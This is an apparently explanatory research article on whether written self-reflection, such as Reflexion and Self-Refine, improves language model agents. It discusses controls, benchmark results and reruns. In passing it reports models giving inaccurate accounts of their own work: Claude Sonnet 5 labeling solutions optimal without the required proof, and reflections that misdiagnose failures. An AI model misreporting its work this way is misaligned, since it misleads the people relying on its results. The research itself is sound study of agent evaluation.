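# Does Written Self-Reflection Improve the Later Behavior of Language Model Agents?

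## What would show that reflection improves later behavior?

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions. The program describes a situation in words, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a drawer, running a command or clicking a link. The program then carries out the action and adds a description of the result to the next prompt. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a feedback loop between the model and its environment. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including everything the agent observed, wrote and did. Many attempts end with an outcome signal, which is information from outside the model about whether the attempt succeeded, such as a test result or a numerical reward.

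Agents fail often, and one popular remedy is easy to set up. After a failure, the program has the model write down what went wrong and what to do differently, then puts that text into the prompt for a later attempt. This text is called a reflection. If the program stores all or part of a reflection for use on later tasks, the stored text is called a lesson. The best-known method of this kind is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). Commercial products now offer similar features, such as "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and curates the memories available to later ones (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

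A second attempt differs from the first in several ways, so it is hard to establish whether the written reflection itself helps.

### Learning through text and learning through weights

A language model's output depends on its prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Sumers and colleagues call language models stateless, meaning nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding program supplies it again. An agent can therefore learn in two ways. Developers can train the model further on records of its attempts, which changes the weights and can affect any later reply. Or the program can save some text and include it in later prompts, without changing the weights. Sumers and colleagues count both as learning, and note that storing language takes fewer resources and less time than updating weights.

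A reflection can affect the later behavior of a frozen model (one whose weights do not change) only if the model reads it. If the program deletes it before the next attempt, that attempt runs as though the reflection had never existed. Experimenters can therefore hold the model, the task and the instructions fixed, edit only the reflection, and measure how later behavior changes.

If a model is trained on reflections, they can change its weights and so affect its later behavior even if it sees no reflections during testing. The fair comparison is a model that went through the same training without reflections. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a control. It keeps two attempts per task, but instead of a reflection, the model gets the raw record of its first attempt and a generic instruction to try again.

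### One failed search

Suppose an agent has twenty steps to find a pair of scissors in a simulated apartment. It opens four kitchen drawers, sees cutlery and tea towels, opens two of the drawers again, looks under the sink and runs out of steps. The program reports a failure and asks for a reflection. The agent writes:

> The attempt failed because I stayed in the kitchen and reopened drawers I had already checked. The four kitchen drawers contain no scissors. Next time I will look in each place only once and begin with the desk in the study.

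The apartment returns to its starting state. On the second attempt the agent goes to the study, opens the desk and finds the scissors. The note may not be the reason it succeeded, because five things have changed since the first attempt.

An agent may succeed after reflecting only because it has had another attempt. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a different search, and an agent looking for scissors might have started in the study even without the reflection. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that finds the scissors 30% of the time has a 51% chance of finding them at least once in two attempts and an 88% chance in six, even if it learns nothing between attempts.

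The agent has also been told that it failed, which is useful even without an explanation. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ruling out one wrong answer raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

The second attempt can also draw on retained observations, which are facts learned in the first. In this example, the fact is that the four drawers hold no scissors. A plain list of the kitchen's contents would have supplied it just as well.

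By the end of the second attempt, the agent has also used more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It used some to write the note and more to act again. Extra text can raise accuracy by itself, and the agent could have used the same tokens for something else.

Finally, the agent reads an interpretation of the failure, which is that it was a mistake to stay in the kitchen and repeat searches, and that it should instead make a single pass starting from the study. Only this interpretation is reflection. The note in the example also contains an observation and the fact that the agent failed, so comparing an agent that has the note with one that has nothing gives only weak evidence about whether reflection itself helps.

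### A control for each ingredient

The simplest control is the retry baseline, in which the agent tries again without writing or reading a reflection. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao et al., 2026) defines a strict version called memory-free retry. The environment resets, and the same model receives the task and its observations from the new attempt, but no text derived from earlier failures. Every method under comparison also shares the same first attempt, so no method starts from a luckier set of failures than another.

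An agent that retries without memory has neither the written reflection nor the information that it failed. To separate the effects of the two, an experimenter can add one sentence to the prompt stating that the previous answer was wrong. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) includes such a "Retry" agent alongside others that receive keywords, general advice, explanations or worked solutions. The content of these longer reflections can be credited with an improvement only if the agents that receive them outperform the Retry agent.

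The control for retained observations is raw-trajectory memory, in which the program pastes the record of the failed attempt into the prompt so that the agent has every fact the reflection could have drawn on. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) adds a list of extracted facts as a useful intermediate between the raw record and a reflection. In one of its illustrations, the location of a configuration file is a fact, while the advice to give up on compiling a C program and use Python is a reflection. The list is useful because a raw record can be very long, so a reflection might work better merely because it is short, and a list of facts is short too. The two categories overlap somewhat, since advice to switch languages because some libraries are missing also contains the fact that they are missing.

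Because reflection uses extra computation, it should be tested in a matched-compute comparison, in which each method may generate the same number of tokens. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, gives the example of a model that answers a question and then goes through three rounds of criticism and rewriting, for a total of seven calls. The fair comparison is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question seven times independently and the program returns the most common answer. This suits questions with a short final answer, but an agent searching an apartment has nothing to vote on, so the spare tokens would have to go into more or longer attempts. Methods given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of compute. Bai and colleagues match the number of attempts and the interaction limit within each, and report token use separately.

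A subtler problem is oracle stopping, which means using the correct answer to decide which attempts the model revises and when revision ends. Say that a share *a* of first answers is correct, and that revision repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Under oracle stopping, the model never revises a correct answer, so *d* is zero and the score cannot fall. A model that starts at 80%, repairs a quarter of its errors and spoils a tenth of its correct answers appears to climb to 85% with oracle stopping, but drops to 77% without it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask the model.

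Some outcome signals are still acceptable. A programmer can run a test suite in ordinary work, so an agent that stops once the tests pass is using information it would have in practice. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a set-up as realistic only if it uses information that would be available in a real application.

The remaining control, a placebo reflection, tests whether the content of a reflection is what helps. It has the form and length of a reflection, but its content is irrelevant, scrambled or empty. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deletes the lesson but leaves its introductory line, corrupts key parts such as the actions it mentions, substitutes a text unrelated to the task, or fills the space with meaningless symbols. *SRPO* (2026) pairs a problem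 with a reflection from a different problem, which keeps the style and length realistic, and also tries one fixed generic reflection that would fit any problem. The generic version is a demanding test because a diagnosis of the actual error adds nothing if "check each step carefully" works as well.

An irrelevant placebo note may distract the agent, so the real reflection could look good only because the placebo hurt performance. Comparing reflection with both a placebo and a retry with no note is safer. The table shows what the agent has on its second attempt under each condition.

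| Condition | News of failure | Observations from the first attempt | Interpretation of the failure | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-free retry | No | No | No | None |
| Retry with notice of failure | Yes | No | No | One sentence |
| Raw-trajectory memory | Yes | All | None beyond the agent's remarks at the time | Often very long |
| Placebo reflection | Yes | No | Irrelevant or empty | Same length as a reflection |
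| Reflection | Yes | Whichever ones the note mentions | Yes | A short note |

Token budgets and the rule for stopping have to be the same in every row.

### Three meanings of "later"

Researchers use the word "reflection" for at least three situations, and "later behavior" means something different in each.

In the narrowest case, the model revises the same answer. It drafts, criticizes and rewrites the answer, and nothing happens in the outside world in between. If the model has only the question and its own earlier output to work from, Huang, Chen and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction. The typical mistake in testing it is a weak first prompt. Suppose a request for a sentence leaves out some words the sentence must contain, and the later request for criticism lists them. The second draft will be better, but an equally complete first request might have had the same effect. Kamoi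 and colleagues therefore require that the first answer be the best the model can produce with the information available to the reviser.

Retrying the same task is different because the environment resets between attempts. If the scissors were in the desk on the first attempt, they will be there on the second. Facts from the first attempt remain just as useful, so raw-trajectory memory is a serious alternative to reflection here. However, "the same task" can mean different things. Bai and colleagues repeat an identical shopping request on one benchmark, but on another, a collection of small computer-control tasks, each attempt uses a new instance of the same kind of task. Details from the previous attempt can then be out of date, although the general approach still applies.

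The most ambitious claim is that reflecting on one task improves behavior on a different one. If the agent has to find a corkscrew in a different apartment, knowing what was in the four old drawers is useless. The lesson "look in each place only once" may still help, but "begin with the desk in the study" will probably waste steps. Cross-task transfer is the change in performance on a new task caused by lessons from a different task, and it can be negative. Measuring it requires comparing performance on the same new tasks with and without the lessons, preferably with a third group that receives lessons from an unrelated source.

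*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more finely between how far lessons transfer. It tests whether an agent avoids a known mistake in the episode that the lesson came from, in a different episode of the same subtask, or in a different subtask. Success at one level doesn't prove success at the next, and a method that does well on retries may have stored little more than the layout of that episode's environment.

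### Why a good note is not evidence of changed behavior

Reflections are often persuasive. They are written in the first person, and they describe a mistake and an intention to do better. But language models are very good at producing plausible text, and an account of a failure is a familiar kind of text. The model that writes the reflection also has no special record of why it acted as it did. It works from the trajectory in its prompt, much as an outside reader would, after the outcome is known.

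Accuracy is a stricter test of a reflection than fluency, but it still doesn't show that the reflection improves later behavior. The scissors agent could write a correct diagnosis and then open the first kitchen drawer again. It could follow its own advice and succeed where a plain retry would have succeeded too. It could also wrongly blame the lighting, go to the study for that reason, and succeed anyway. The quality of the note and the quality of the next attempt therefore need separate measurements. *BenchTrace* tests them separately. In one test, a model has to detect that an episode contains a failure, locate the steps where it happened and diagnose the cause. In another, an agent that has had the chance to learn from a similar failure takes over an episode just before a known mistake, and the test checks whether the agent avoids it.

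The knowing-doing gap is the difference between stating the right thing to do and doing it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures it by asking a model to work out which option a standard decision rule favors, then comparing the result with the option the model picks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between failures caused by missing information and failures to act on available information. A reflection can remedy the first kind by supplying the missing information, but it is much less clear that one more correct sentence in the prompt will help an agent that already had the information and did not act on it.

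Zhao and colleagues directly test whether an agent uses its stored experience by altering the text and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. If a scrambled note leads to the same actions as the original, the original was not guiding them. If the actions do change, the note influenced the agent, but it may not have helped. If the scissors had been in a fifth kitchen drawer, the same confidently worded reflection would have sent the agent to the study, and a plain retry might have found them sooner.

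## What did the Reflexion experiments show?

Much of the research on agents that learn from written notes builds on Reflexion or uses it as a baseline. Shinn and colleagues reported large gains on household chores, trivia questions and programming problems without changing any model's weights. They also ran retry baselines and a few ablations (versions of the method with one part removed), which give some early evidence about which part produced the gains. Their main models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the scores reflect the abilities of those models.

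### How the algorithm works

Reflexion has three components. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and the self-reflection model writes about it. A single language model can fill all three roles with different prompts. A run goes like this:

1. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory, τ₀.
2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, r₀, which is often just success or failure.
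3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads τ₀, r₀ and any reflections already in memory. It writes a new reflection, sr₀, about what went wrong and what to do instead, and the program adds this to memory.
4. The environment resets, and the actor starts again with the memory in its prompt. The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

The memory usually holds only the latest one to three reflections, because the models of the time could not process long prompts. In the household tasks, the actor's prompt no longer includes the trajectory after the reset, so information from that attempt carries over only if a reflection mentions it. In the programming tasks, the next prompt also includes the previous program and its test results.

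Shinn and colleagues compare a reflection to a gradient, the quantity that determines which way a training algorithm adjusts a model's weights. A bare score shows only that the actor failed, while a reflection also suggests what to change. The comparison is loose because a gradient is calculated from the error, whereas a reflection may misidentify the error's cause.

The evaluator matters because it determines whether the model reflects at all. To evaluate the model's attempts, Shinn and colleagues used a hand-written rule for household tasks, the reference answer for trivia questions, and tests written by the model itself for programs. If the model grades its own answers, it may never reflect. In a token-matched test by Mirzaei, the smaller model never marked its own answers wrong, so it never wrote a reflection.

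### The results in 2023

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. Shinn and colleagues ran GPT-3 in 134 of its environments using ReAct, a prompting style in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions. The simulator signals only that a task is complete, so the program needed its own rule for giving up. It ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The retry baseline followed the same rule but started again without writing a reflection.

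The Reflexion agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. The baseline stopped improving between trials 6 and 7, and its rate of failure from hallucination settled at 22%. Typically, the agent acted as if it was holding an object it had never picked up.

The baseline's stall is good evidence that Reflexion offered more than extra attempts. If every task had a reasonable chance of being solved on each new try, the baseline would have kept improving. Either the model had almost no chance of solving the remaining tasks without notes, or it was producing almost the same attempt each time.

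Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When the agent used ReAct and could search Wikipedia before answering, accuracy rose from 0.39 to 0.51 with GPT-4, from 0.26 to 0.38 with GPT-3.5, and from 0.30 to 0.55 with the older text-davinci-003. When the prompt already contained the relevant passages, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Text-davinci-003 gained more than GPT-4 in both setups, although Shinn and colleagues suggest that the ability to self-correct emerges in stronger models.

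Between trials, the program compared the agent's answer with the reference answer and accepted only an exact match. The agent retried a question only if it had been wrong, and gave up after three failures in a row. Because correct answers were never retried, a setup known as oracle stopping, the score could not fall. The baselines could retry too, but none of them solved any question they had failed on the first trial, even with random sampling turned on. That is surprisingly bad for plain retrying, and a later rerun did not reproduce it.

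The signal can also reveal the answer. One of the printed examples asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent answers Doherty and learns that this is incorrect, which leaves only Craig. On its second attempt, it concludes that Craig has been in more bands even though it counts seven for each musician, and its answer is marked correct.

The programming results don't have this problem. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. The model wrote up to six tests of its own for each problem, and the agent used those tests, rather than the benchmark's hidden ones, to decide when to revise. It still got outside information from running its programs, but that information would also be available in practice. Reflexion also raised GPT-4's score from 70.9% to 75.4% on a Rust translation of MBPP, another set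 of short programming problems. On 40 hard LeetCode problems, the number solved rose from three to six (7.5% to 15.0%).

### What was in the desk-lamp note

An ALFWorld example in the paper shows how a reflection can help for reasons other than its diagnosis. The agent has to use a desk lamp to examine a mug. It searches several drawers, then finds the mug on desk 1, where the list of visible objects also includes a desk lamp. It takes the mug to desk 2, which has no lamp, and twice tries to use one there, and the attempt fails.

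In its reflection, the agent blames its failure on not looking for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there. On the next trial it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

The diagnosis is doubtful because the mug and the lamp were on the same desk, so the order of finding them made no difference. On the second trial, the agent took the mug first anyway. It needed to know where the lamp was, an observation it had retained from the first trial.

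The ALFWorld retry baseline had no access to such facts, because the program discarded everything at the reset. The gap between Reflexion and that baseline therefore includes both the benefit of interpreting a failure and the benefit of remembering where things are. Shinn and colleagues say one of the two main ways memory helped was by letting an agent search a room thoroughly over several trials when there were too many surfaces to check in one. They did not test an ALFWorld agent that kept the facts but wrote no reflection.

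### Two attempts to isolate the reflection

A HotpotQA experiment in Reflexion partly separates the value of interpreting a past attempt from the value of remembering facts found in it. Every attempt came with the same relevant passages in the prompt, so the agent had no locations or search results to remember. Adding a reflection to the agent's most recent trajectory raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over showing the trajectory alone. But the test had 100 questions, so the gain was eight questions, and the reflecting agent also generated more text.

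The other ablation used GPT-4 on the 50 hardest problems in a Rust translation of HumanEval.

| Version | Share solved | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 0.52 | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 0.60 | 30 |
| Tests and reflection | 0.68 | 34 |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether a program was correct, so it could not stop early. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to harmful edits. With tests but no reflection, the model received compiler errors and failed tests, but its revisions produced no net improvement. Only tests and reflection together beat the base model. On this evidence, reflection helps when it interprets real feedback and does harm without any.

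However, the eight-point gain amounts to only four problems. Even in the most favorable case, where adding reflection fixed four programs and broke none, a two-sided sign test would give *p* = 0.125, which is weak evidence by the usual standards.

The prompts also required the actor to reply with only the improved function body, so a model that skipped the reflection couldn't reason in words before rewriting its code. GPT-4 may have solved the four extra problems because it could reason in writing first. That would be a real benefit, but it wouldn't require the model to carry a lesson from one attempt to the next.

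### Where Reflexion did not help

Shinn and colleagues also reported that Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. They ran Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improving and had no significant advantage over ReAct alone. The agent's reflections were not helpful. Shinn and colleagues think this happened because the store's search engine requires varied and inventive queries, and the agent could not move beyond its first approach. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the observations show the agent which actions are available.

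StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) later tested small models and found that reflection at best matched sampling new programs without reference to earlier attempts.

The most informative failure is the Python version of MBPP, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues trace this to the tests the model wrote. When a wrong program passes them, the agent submits it without reflecting. Among programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

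This explains why Reflexion gained so little on MBPP, but it can't fully explain why it scored three points below the baseline. A wrong first program that passed its own tests would have been wrong for the base model too. Unless the three points are noise, the agent must have replaced correct programs with incorrect ones. Tests that wrongly rejected correct programs may have caused this. In the same set of measurements, 59% of the MBPP programs that failed their own tests were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. In those cases the model had to explain a mistake that did not exist. Shinn and colleagues considered these false alarms less harmful than wrong programs passing, since the model might notice that the test was at fault and leave the program alone.

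### Reruns of the original benchmarks

*MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the experiments with the original generation of models and replicated the basic result. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct and 44% with Reflexion after five trials, the same 12-point gain that Shinn and colleagues list for that model. On HumanEval, GPT-4 went from 81.7% to 89.4% with one reflection and one retry, a somewhat smaller gain than in the original experiment.

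The method looks less impressive in the experiments' logs than in the scores. Reflections often restated the faulty reasoning or made superficial changes, and the next program contained the same off-by-one error. In one case, the task was to add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list, in a function named "double_the_difference". After a failure, the model concluded from the name that it should double the difference between the elements, and rewrote the whole function to do that. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found similar repetition on an open-ended task, where the original type of failure recurred at a rate of 85% across 567 attempts made after reflecting.

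Ozer and colleagues also found that exact-match grading can mislead an agent that was right. Asked for a brewery in Escondido, an agent using their multi-agent variant of Reflexion answered "Stone Brewing Co". The reference answer was "Stone Brewing", so the grading program marked it wrong. In the fifth trial, the agent was still searching for another brewery when it ran out of actions.

Bai and colleagues reran ALFWorld and HotpotQA with GPT-4o mini, giving Reflexion and memory-free retry the same first trial. On ALFWorld, both started at 56.7%. By the third trial, Reflexion had reached 76.1% and retry 67.2%. Reflexion solved no more tasks after that, while retry kept improving and reached 74.6% by the sixth trial. In the 2023 experiments, the retry baseline had stopped improving instead.

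On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 36% to 50% over five trials with plain retry and from 36% to 49% with Reflexion. Plain retry recovered 14 failed questions here, whereas Shinn and colleagues' baselines had recovered none on this benchmark. The size of Reflexion's advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the model retries without help. This doesn't show that the original result was mistaken, because the models and settings differ.

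Bai and colleagues also tested whether reflections changed the agent's behavior by withholding its stored reflections on randomly chosen trials. On ALFWorld, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 10.9% of episodes when it saw its reflections and 37.6% when it did not. Exact repeats never succeeded, but most of the changed sequences failed too.

Reflexion also solved 15 ALFWorld tasks that retry missed, but missed 13 that retry solved. Withholding the reflections a quarter of the time gave the highest score, 81.3%, although the evidence that this beats always showing them is weak. A plausible explanation is that a reflection commits the agent to one account of its failure, which saves time when the account is right but wastes the remaining trials when it is wrong.

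### Reflexion with newer models

In their main experiment, Bai and colleagues tested three small or fast models from 2026 on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of short computer-control tasks. Each agent had up to six trials. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, the difference in percentage points with its 95% interval, and the ratio of Reflexion's token use to retry's.

| Benchmark and model | Retry | Reflexion | Difference | Tokens |
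|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) | 1.2× |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) | 1.7× |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) | 1.5× |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | +6.0 (0.0 to +12.0) | 3.1× |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | +16.0 (+8.0 to +25.0) | 3.6× |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | −4.0 (−12.0 to +4.0) | 2.1× |

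Agents did better with Reflexion in four of the six settings, but only one interval lies entirely above zero. That interval is for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, the benchmark Shinn and colleagues had abandoned after four trials. The model failed 72 of the 100 shopping requests on the shared first trial, and later solved 27 of those 72 with reflections and 11 without. Reflection can therefore help on shopping tasks, despite the null result of 2023. GLM-4.7-FlashX did slightly worse with reflections on both benchmarks, which suggests that the model matters at least as much as the task.

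Even GPT-5.4 nano could repeat a failed purchase. One customer wanted a foundation in shade MN4. The agent bought a product in that shade and failed, tried a different product without the shade, and then went back to the first product on each of its four remaining trials.

Many recent papers include Reflexion only as a baseline, so they provide little evidence about whether reflection helps. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) lists ALFWorld success rates of 21.8% and 42.7% for Reflexion with two Qwen2.5 models, taken from earlier papers, and 48.0% for GPT-4o with ordinary prompting. These scores are far below 130 out of 134, but without a retry baseline they can't show how much the reflections added. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) groups Reflexion with "memoryless" methods, presumably because its notes last for only one task.

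The name Reflexion is now also used for different procedures. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), the agent reflects in the middle of an episode, with no reset or second trial. On 250 requests involving several household devices, five of six models scored lower with Reflexion than with ReAct, but by at most 1.1 points, well within the margin of error. On 25 harder tasks about recovering from failures, two models scored higher with Reflexion and four scored lower, again with wide error margins. These results are weak evidence against reflecting during a task, and they don't show whether notes help a later attempt.

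### Coding agents

Modern coding agents already reread their work, run it and fix errors, so an extra instruction to reflect may be redundant. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested this on FoamBench, a benchmark of engineering simulations. One version of the agent had to reflect on its files before running the simulation, and the other did not. Both solved 106 of 110 tasks. Reflection could have added at most four solved tasks, and the agent reflected before it had a failed attempt to learn from.

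*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more favorable test. Twelve GPT, Claude and Gemini models had to write programs for 81 moderately sized optimization problems, using prescribed methods that break each problem into smaller ones. A program had to run within a minute, apply the method correctly and come within 1% of the best possible solution. A separate model read the code to check the method and wrote down its reasons for any rejection.

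Both groups of agents shared the same first attempt. If it failed, one group started again from the original task with no memory. In the other group, the model read the failed code, the output and any reasons for rejection, and wrote advice. It then tried again with the old program and the advice.

Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. A single retry solved 94 of these with reflection and 67 without it. After up to ten attempts, the totals were 117 with reflection and 110 without, so reflection mostly helped the models succeed in fewer attempts. It increased token use for nine of the eleven models whose token counts could be compared. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem on the first attempt, so they had no failures to reflect on.

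The benefit of reflection depended on the feedback. When the agent had the checking model's reasons for rejecting a program's method, the next attempt with reflection passed the same check in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 40 of 101 for fresh attempts. When the agent knew only that its solution was not good enough, reflection fixed 25 of 64 failures. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly of this second kind, solved 75 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without.

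Much of reflection's overall advantage comes from one error by one model. Claude Sonnet 5 often labeled a solution optimal without proving it, which the task rules forbade. On one problem about cutting stock material into pieces, its answer matched the best possible value, but it had not done the check needed to justify the label. With reflection, it added the check on the second attempt. Without reflection, it repeated the unproven label in all ten attempts, and nothing in its prompt identified the label as the problem. If solutions with unproven labels count as successes, reflection's lead after one retry shrinks from 27 problems to 8.

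Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not separate the effect of the old program from that of the checker's reasons and the advice. The experiment did not include a control agent that received the old program and the reasons for rejection directly, without a reflection. A sentence explaining that the optimality claim needs a proof might have been enough to produce the same effect.

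## Can a model correct itself with no outside information?

In the Reflexion experiments, the agent received outside information between attempts, even if it was only the output of its own tests. In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets no such information, so it has to judge its own answer, decide whether to change it, and find a better one. Published results on whether this works conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of task and the wording of the prompts.

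### Generate, criticize, revise

The best-known version is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which uses one model and three prompts. The model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and then writes a new version that follows the feedback. The feedback prompt includes examples that name a specific fault and propose a specific change. The program repeats the feedback and revision steps at most four times, keeping the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. In one example, the model writes a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to *n*. It then criticizes the loop as slow and suggests the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which it uses in the next draft.

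The loop helped on six of seven tasks. With GPT-4, the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. When a text had to include 20 to 30 given concepts, coverage rose from 15% to 45%. The largest reported gain was in dialogue, where judges preferred the refined reply 74.6% of the time and the first draft 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues list the difference between these shares as an improvement of 49.2 points. But two equally good replies would have received 50% each, so the refined replies were about 25 points above an even split.

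On the seventh task, grade-school mathematics, the loop barely changed accuracy. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Since about a quarter of its answers were wrong, it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains rose to more than 5 points.

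Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases in which the loop failed to improve a program or a solution. In 61% of them, the model suggested an unsuitable fix in its feedback, and in 33% it located the error in the wrong place. Only 6% failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly. Most of the failures therefore came from bad feedback, and a model that needs to be told where its error is cannot supply that information itself.

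### Scores with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues focused on reasoning, where earlier papers had reported large gains. They used GSM8K (1,319 grade-school math problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, this time without access to Wikipedia. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. To save money, they tested every model except GPT-3.5 on samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

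They ran this procedure once with oracle stopping and once with the model deciding whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Oracle stopping | No oracle, one round | No oracle, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
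| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with oracle stopping, and after two rounds without it every score had fallen.

Even the gains with oracle stopping are weak evidence of reasoning. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing at random among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reflecting. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing but reached only 85.5% by reflecting, presumably because it often kept its first answer.

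GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply on CommonSenseQA because the review prompt instructed it to find problems with its answer, and the wrong options in this benchmark tend to be loosely relevant to the question, so there is usually some reason to switch. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, but when it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

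In two of the printed examples, the review text has little to do with any actual error. The first problem is to find what a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a calculation mistake. In the second problem, about gift bags for a party, GPT-3.5 had subtracted the absent guests twice. In its review, it instead rejected the correct figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which was given in the problem, but its new answer was still right.

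Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did much worse, falling from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K over two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo lost 0.5 to 3.5 points on the same benchmark, depending on the round and on which of three review prompts it got. Half a point is one question out of 200, so the safest conclusion for this model is that revision did not help.

Huang and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. If the first prompt is good, the model's first answer is already its best response to that prompt. A request for criticism adds no facts about the problem, and the extra words can lead the model away from that answer.

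### Weak first prompts and leading second prompts

Huang and colleagues also trace one of Self-Refine's largest gains to a weak first prompt. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, only the feedback prompt made clear that the text had to include all of them. In the original experiment with ChatGPT, coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0% over seven calls to the model. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for a paragraph that used all the concepts, coverage was 81.8% with a single call. Running the Self-Refine loop after that call reduced coverage to 75.1%.

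A poor prompt can also make revision look worse than it is. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that this happened to Huang and colleagues. Their first objection concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Randomness when the model judges an answer can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, so Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, where the model always takes the most probable word. Their second objection is that asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. Asked where one finds a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field", but it switched to "tropical forest" when asked to find problems. It kept "field" when the prompt neutrally asked it to verify the answer.

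Liu and colleagues compared three prompts on six benchmarks: the original review prompt, one that asks whether the answer is correct or incorrect, and one without any such words.

| Model | Before revision | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
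| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
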